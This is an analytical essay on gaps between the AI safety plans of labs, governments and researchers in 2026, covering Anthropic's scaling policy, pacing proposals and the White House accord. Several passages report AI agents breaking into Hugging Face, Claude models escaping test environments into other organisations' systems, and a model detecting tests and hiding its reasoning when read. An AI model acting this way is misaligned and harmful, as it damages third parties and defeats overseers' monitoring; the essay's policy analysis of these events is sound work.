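# Responsibility gaps between the AI safety plans of labs, governments and researchers

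## What it means for a risk to have no owner

AI companies, governments and safety researchers all publish plans for the risks of advanced AI. Each leaves part of the work to others, and sometimes two of them leave the same part to each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow down, and that some of the necessary coordination between companies "will require government support". About two weeks later President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with leaders of six technology companies. "They're going to police themselves," he told reporters, according to *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (The Korea Times, 2026). Nobody had agreed to set a binding limit on the pace of development for every company.

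### The actors and their plans

Labs are the companies that train the most capable, or "frontier", AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others. A lab's main planning document is its safety framework, which explains how the lab evaluates catastrophic risks. Labs also publish system cards, which describe a particular model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York already require both documents by law, and asks for federal rules that would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

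Governments plan through laws, executive orders, agreements with industry, and agencies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The September agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), is unusual because a president and the companies he might regulate both signed it.

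Safety researchers work in universities, nonprofits and labs. Their plans are research agendas and policy proposals. Some researchers work for external evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, which are organisations outside a lab that test its models or check its safety claims.

These documents differ considerably in how binding they are. A statute binds people who never agreed to it, a lab can rewrite its own framework, and an essay by a chief executive commits the company to very little. All of them count as safety plans here because each is a published statement of what an actor will do about AI risk. They reveal just as much about what the actor expects others to do.

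### Reliance and ownership

A reliance is a step that one actor's plan needs and that the actor expects someone else to take. Amodei's is easy to see because he names the government. Others are harder to find. A reviewer in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal AI law looks like a list of duties but is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Third-party audits and evaluations for severe risks, which are among the blueprint's central demands, cannot work until other things are in place. A hidden reliance is worse than an open one because nobody can volunteer for a step that hasn't been written down.

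An owner is an actor that has undertaken to handle a risk, has the means to do so, and answers to someone if it fails. The September accord is a good test of this definition, and it does contain undertakings. Its signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*). They also promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

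Accepting responsibility is only one condition of ownership. Another is answerability, and the accord provides little of it. It carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The committee that would hear of failures belongs to the company's own board. Trump did say he would name someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An overseer with no penalties to impose can still demand explanations, which would add some answerability.

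Recruits and customers can put real pressure on companies to act responsibly. Amodei relies on this pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a new recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He adds that customers can have a similar effect. But recruits and customers can only punish failures that they hear about and care about. For a risk that falls mainly on third parties, such as a cyberattack on somebody else's servers, market pressure seems a weak substitute for a body that can demand an explanation and impose a penalty.

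An actor can also meet the definition without being the right owner. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the pace of AI to Amodei, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This objection is about who should own the risk, which is a separate question from whether anyone owns it.

A responsibility gap is a risk, or a step needed to control it, that has no owner even when all the plans are considered together. For example, a lab that leaves bioterrorism law out of its safety framework has not left a gap if a legislature has passed such a law and somebody enforces it.

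### Obligation, ability and causal influence

Two people can agree that a government is "responsible" for a risk and mean different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility into three parts: obligation (who should address a risk), capability (who can address it), and causal influence (whose failure to act allows the harm to happen). They argue that even a well-understood risk can persist if responsibility is diffuse or falls to actors who lack the ability to act.

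The pace of AI development is a case where a party seems able to reduce a risk but has not accepted an obligation to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to pace their work, with little setup time. But the administration still holds that policing AI companies is the companies' own job, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Whether or not it accepts the job, the government also has causal influence if the labs would not slow down on their own, because its inaction then allows harm it could have prevented.

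A party can have an obligation without the other parts of ownership. Suppose a legislature orders an agency to keep dangerous models off the market, but only the developer knows enough about a model to tell whether it is dangerous. The National Law Review cites this difference in technical knowledge as a reason independent testing matters so much for frontier AI. The agency has a duty it cannot carry out. If a dangerous model then causes harm, the agency's failure to act did not allow that harm, because the agency could not have prevented it.

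A bystander can also have causal influence over a risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no duty to contain OpenAI's agents and no means of correcting them, but once they were attacking its systems, whether they got in depended on its defences.

The full owner of a risk has accepted the obligation to address it, has the ability to do so, and answers for failure, which gives the owner a reason to care about what its inaction allows.

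### Four forms of gap

Gaps between plans take four forms, each of which leaves a different trace in the documents.

1. Nobody mentions the risk. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The controls in the September accord all attach to a company, so an agent with no company behind it would fall outside them, and it would fall into a gap if no other plan dealt with it.
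2. Two actors each name the other. A lab leaves binding rules on pace to the government, and the government leaves restraint to the labs.
3. An actor accepts the risk but lacks the means. The accord's signatories promised outside audits without settling what an auditor must test or who the auditors would be.
4. An actor accepts the risk only if others act first. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but his plan makes common limits on the rate of progress depend on other labs and, in part, on government help with the legal obstacles.

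A risk that no document mentions is the hardest to find. When two parties each assign a task to the other, the gap is easy to spot for anyone who reads both documents but nearly invisible to someone who reads only one, since each document does assign the task to somebody. When a party takes on a task without the means to do it, the risk looks covered on paper, and the shortfall may only show when someone tries to carry out the work.

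It can be sensible for a lab to slow down only if others do, because a lab that slows down alone may hand its lead to a less careful rival. But if every lab sets that condition, none of them will slow down, even if they all agree on the goal. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. That did not by itself commit OpenAI to a limit.

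The dispute over pace is also only partly a case of two actors naming each other, because each side accepts some of the work. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to work out voluntary standards in the meantime, and by the end of November Anthropic had taken some further steps on its own. The accord's signatories conceded that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law. The part without an owner is fairly narrow, namely a limit on the speed of the industry as a whole. The signatories made every company responsible for "its own technology", which does not cover the speed of a race among several companies.

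### The older meaning of the term

Philosophers used the phrase "responsibility gap" for a problem about blame long before labs had safety frameworks. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias asked who is responsible when a machine that learns does damage. He starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because people don't expect candles to explode.

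A learning machine upsets this arrangement by changing its own rules while it is in use. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The elevator had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, and its manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

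*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the literature since then as ranging from fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the problem, with constructive proposals in between. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reject both extremes and argue that the term covers at least four problems. Matthias described the first, a gap in culpability. A gap in moral accountability arises when, for example, a doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system helped to make. A gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. A gap in active responsibility arises when the people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. This division has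 not settled the terminology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones.

The active responsibility gap is the closest of these to a gap between safety plans, since both concern harm that somebody should prevent. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci focus largely on individuals, such as engineers who consider only a system's technical benefits. A gap between plans lies between organisations, so it could persist even if every engineer in every lab were conscientious.

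Blame and ownership can each exist without the other. The elevator company might have fully owned the safety of its elevators and kept all its promises, and still not be to blame for the missed meeting. A court might readily blame a lab for an attack by its model even though no plan had given anyone the job of stopping such attacks. The agent that outlives its owner could leave nobody who owns the risk and nobody to blame. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize such an agent's operating funds, an idea they borrow from maritime law, which lets authorities arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach.

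The two problems are still connected in practice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. If a lab expects that nobody will be able to hold it culpable for a harm, it has less reason to commit to preventing it.

### When divided work is not a gap

It is normal for labs and governments to depend on each other. Nobody wants each lab to write its own criminal law, or a ministry to train frontier models just to study them. Amodei compares his proposal for evaluators inside the labs to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The bank creates no gap by leaving supervision to them, because they have accepted the work, can see what the bank is doing, and answer to the regulator.

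When one actor's plan relies on a second actor to take a step, the two have divided the work between them only if the second has committed to that step, has the means to take it, and answers to someone for it. That commitment must also not depend on the first actor, or each plan will be relying on the other. If any of these conditions is unmet, there is a gap at that step, even if each document looks complete by itself.

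The test relies on published texts, so it can miss work that an agency has never announced and count work that a lab has announced but is not doing. Finding no owner in the texts is a reason to look for one elsewhere, but it does not prove that none exists.

Outside verification of Anthropic's safety practices does fairly well on this test. Anthropic needs outsiders to do it, and embedded evaluators had begun work there by November, although that alone does not settle whom they answer to. A binding limit on the whole industry's pace does badly, because Amodei relies on the government for it, while the president expects the companies to police themselves, and each company has promised to look after its own models.

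## What labs leave to governments and to each other

A lab that promises to manage the risks of its own models still has to decide what to do when rivals take less care, or when a safeguard is beyond what one company can build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, addresses both questions. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early November, days before Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the policy's thresholds.

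The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. It has four main parts: a table of capability thresholds and safeguards, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, Risk Reports published every three to six months, and rules on who inside the company approves what.

### Promises and recommendations

The table has four thresholds:

- Known weapons: AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
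- New weapons: AI that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.
- Sabotage: AI that people rely on so heavily, and trust with so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself.

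For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to keep meeting the recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee that it will. For new weapons and automated research, it recommends more than it commits to doing itself.

To guard against new weapons, Anthropic will extend its existing protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, to more kinds of use. But it recommends much more demanding safeguards, which would probably defeat even well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying threats and send policymakers ideas for detecting and responding to them early. That leaves the detection and response to somebody else, presumably governments.

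The automated-research threshold, the one Anthropic reached in November, can be met in two ways. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, in which Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

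Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If a lab normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, its effective scale grows ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. In July Anthropic also ruled out a case that had caused confusion. The company does not count the threshold as met if AI tools only keep overall progress steady while other sources of progress run out, however much the tools contribute.

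Anthropic's plan and its recommendations at this threshold compare as follows.

| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft, including by states | Complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security; become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Even users and thieves with the backing of a top-tier state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
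| Insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour | Even malicious employees with the fullest access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe |
| The AI's own behaviour | Assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, even allowing for AI tampering with the evidence |
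| Outside scrutiny | Publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert | Third parties should ideally judge whether each developer's argument is good enough |

Anthropic's plan lists projects to complete rather than the demonstrated results that the recommendations call for. The company could finish every project and still be unable to argue convincingly that a foreign intelligence service could not steal its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic acknowledges this, saying that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but does not guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

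The plan is also less binding than its wording suggests. The security projects, logs and internal testing correspond to goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. Anthropic does sometimes meet these goals. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that it had launched the moonshot projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

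Anthropic's recommendations also rely on what others do. They call for security at roughly the fourth level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, but the exact requirement depends on the attackers. Under them, a developer must protect its model weights from the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, but it need not treat labs within such a regime as threats. Binding rules for every lab would therefore make each lab's security task somewhat easier. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its recommendations is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. If this happens through national regulation, it wants countries to harmonise their rules.

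### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

The policy was stricter until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original version, from September 2023, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

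Anthropic replaced this promise in a complete rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) argued that parts of the old approach had worked. The promise had pushed the company to build better safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But the thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. Slower studies, including an extensive laboratory trial, gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

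Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other labs and governments to act. But the evidence was ambiguous, which weakened the case for action, and the political climate in the United States had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards implied by the higher levels were also more than any one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the top level of RAND's security scale, which is meant to withstand priority operations by the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

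Anthropic also warns in the policy that if a careful developer slowed down alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not arisen when it rewrote the policy, but it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for.

These are different reasons for withdrawing a promise, and they require different help from governments. A company that cannot build defences against a hostile intelligence service needs a government's expertise, while one that could delay its next model but fears that a careless rival would overtake it needs the government to impose binding rules on that rival.

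The old promise also relied on governments, but less openly. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had always expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped to be able to work with governments around the world by the time it needed them. Readers of the 2023 promise could have thought Anthropic was able to keep it alone, and the rewrite at least made the dependence easy to see. Its timing still invites suspicion, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automated AI research, while admitting that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out.

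### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains promises to delay, but they apply only when competitors are in a particular position. In these promises, "highly capable" means only a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, and will delay until it does. If just one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make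 a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A close race in which a serious rival has weak safeguards meets none of these conditions for delay. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the omission looks deliberate. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it keeps that decision for itself.

Anthropic also relies on its rivals for information. It admits that it will often know too little to tell which situation it is in, and it hopes other developers will invest in demonstrating their safety in ways outsiders can check. If a rival had excellent safeguards but kept them secret, Anthropic's promise to match them would not be triggered.

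The policy has a special procedure for decisions that rest on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one lab's model adds, given that other labs' models exist anyway. It applies if Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other labs. The Risk Report must then cover four more subjects:

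1. how Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
2. how that comparison affected its assessment of risk;
3. any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy;
4. what Anthropic did to make the public aware of the risk and to encourage suitable regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, is not enough. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance, must also explicitly approve the Risk Report. This adds a real check, but it is still internal to the company. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees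 together can overrule the trust.

The fourth subject builds reliance on government into the procedure. Anthropic may go ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, but it must record what it did to get that risk regulated. It meets this requirement by asking for regulation, whether or not any government agrees. The policy does prevent one kind of evasion, since Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what other labs are already doing.

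OpenAI had already changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Anthropic's appendix, by contrast, requires more of Anthropic when competitors are careful. But the two frameworks have similar effects in a close race against a careless competitor, because OpenAI may lower its requirements and Anthropic has no duty to delay.

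Neither clause stops a lab from being more careful than required. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its new Astra model was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The test results were hard to interpret. Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had said they could not determine whether it was safe.

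### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so the first news about the threshold came in its prospectus. In an amended version on 2 November, the company warned that it might be about to meet the definition of dramatic acceleration, as Infobae reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic also warned that data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

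Three days later, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the policy's definition and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on its assessment.

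On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

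The difference affects what the policy required next. Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, the company had met the threshold but did not yet have a model that triggered this duty. The table supports the opposite reading, since it includes external review in Anthropic's plan for the threshold as a whole.

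In either case, reviewers cannot stop a model, because the decision remains with Anthropic's leaders. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish their disagreements and any concerns about Anthropic's conduct. They cannot have a financial interest in the company.

The policy also requires Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets the matching recommendations. A promise to delay would have applied if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close, which would have been difficult to claim. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. The promise to match careful competitors would have needed strong evidence that all the relevant ones could show they had contained catastrophic risk. Without either kind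 of evidence, the policy did not require Anthropic to delay. It only recommended that a developer at this point be able to make the arguments about states, insiders and the models' own goals.

Anthropic's 2025 policy would probably have required more. It also had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI development, with required safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The definition of the threshold has since changed, so it is uncertain whether the company would have crossed the old one at the same time.

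Anthropic went further than the current policy required. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The start moved from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic postponed it to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits the developer's intentions. It will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January, but it is continuing smaller-scale research.

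Mynavi News lists other changes at Anthropic. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. As an experiment, it also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Security and safety researchers may use the model during those two weeks once Anthropic has confirmed that this is safe.

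Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus of 26 October disclosed a training delay of more than a month, in a section on risks to investors. Anthropic declared the threshold met two weeks later, so the delay should not be read as a response to that announcement.

The delay probably did little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the slowdown as two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic continued its research while the training run was on hold. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid automation would have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar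 work by about four.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence: a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress might accelerate, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

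All of these estimates measure how long dangerous capabilities would be delayed, but Anthropic gave other reasons for its six weeks. Better protection against theft could be very valuable even if superintelligence arrives on almost the same day. But time was central to Amodei's own case. In his first essay on pacing, he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. No estimate of the delay from Anthropic's voluntary steps is close to a year.

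### What the pacing essays ask of governments

Amodei published the first essay in September for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

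He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive or act independently well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Current models can, so researchers could now use extra time well. He proposed three steps, each of which would require different parties to act. In November he added an outline for legislation, which includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

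| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each lab | Each lab, and governments for labs that do not volunteer | Evaluators are working at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to admit them |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Labs in democratic countries together, with government support where coordination is legally difficult | Rival chief executives have expressed support, but there is no common limit |
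| Coordination with authoritarian states | The US and other democratic governments | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| A wait before using a new model to build the next | Anthropic for its own 14 days, legislators for 60 to 90 days across the industry | Anthropic is testing the shorter wait, and the longer one is a proposal |

Anthropic can take only the first of these steps, and a short version of the last, on its own. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

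Many people inside the labs take the same view. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter about the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted the means to carry out a slowdown but did not call for one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

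Responses to Amodei's September essay split the same way. Alberto reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Sam Altman in supporting it. The labs most needed help from the US and Chinese governments, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's development.

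Even a willing government would have had much to build before it could rely on outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's reviewer found that the audits OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint calls for still lack the methods and institutions they need. When Anthropic wrote external review into its own policy, it noted that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for that kind of work, and it called its approach an experiment. If a law required every lab to undergo such reviews, there would not yet be enough people able to carry them out.

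### An honest limit or a weaker pledge

The best argument for the rewrite is that a promise protects nobody if the lab cannot keep it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic will not follow in practice. GovAI also welcomes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as gains in transparency, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Anthropic rejected the easier option of keeping the old promise and defining the missing safety levels so loosely that it was certain to meet them, because it considered this contrary to the promise's intent.

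GovAI is concerned that other labs might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. But the weakening had already begun the year before, when OpenAI added its clause about competitors.

Tech Trenches is much more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin training, and what counts as safety research, which may use a new model at once, or capabilities research, which must wait 14 days. Commercial products came out on schedule, two of them ten days before the company's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches admits that purchases by index funds may explain part of the rise.

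Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up the development of more capable AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company in that position has a strong reason to prefer a wait of 14 days to one of several months. Amodei has promised to stop if he realises that AI cannot be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how he would come to realise this.

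Some evidence counts against a purely cynical account. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches itself believes that Anthropic moved the training run. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its lead by doing so. If that is right, the company has accepted a commercial loss at least once.

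GovAI's defence of the policy is convincing about security against the most capable states, which Anthropic could not achieve alone, but less convincing about delay. Anthropic could have promised at least a short delay on reaching the threshold, because it did not need a rival's consent or a new law to hold back a training run for six weeks. The collective-action argument is much stronger for a delay of a year, because a competitor could overtake Anthropic in that time. The policy does not distinguish between short and long delays.

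Reporting risks candidly also helps only if somebody acts on the report. If Anthropic reports that its models pose a high absolute risk, the warning goes to its board, its trust, its staff, any external reviewers and the public, but under the policy only the company's leaders, board and trust have a say in whether it proceeds with a model.

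## What governments leave to labs

If Anthropic warns that its models are dangerous, someone outside the company has to be able to act on the warning, most obviously a government. How much a government could do depends on its plan. Government plans are easiest to compare on four questions: who decides how much risk is acceptable, who tests the models, who can stop a release, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules. In almost every plan, companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but the plans differ much more in what a government can do once a company has decided.

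### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social network, on 29 September 2026, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
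2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

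The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls should achieve. A company could tolerate a lot of risk, build controls to match, and pass its audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. According to The Korea Times, Elon Musk said the executives had agreed to grade each other's homework, which he thought much better than each company grading its own. The published layers have the companies develop standards together, but do not have them audit each other.

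The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Trump signed as president, but the companies are to carry out all four layers and hold the regular meetings.

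It is a little unclear how firmly the companies committed themselves. Eastland notes that, in the text, companies "should" put the four layers in place. But the signatories also wrote that each was committed to doing so whether or not it was required. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that fails to police itself faces no legal penalty.

The accord changed little for some signatories. AP reported that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had previously committed to outside evaluators. The line about hacking was a response to recent events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, as well as testing incidents at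 Meta and OpenAI. The day before the signing, OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. Under the accord, only the company itself can decide to stop a release in this way.

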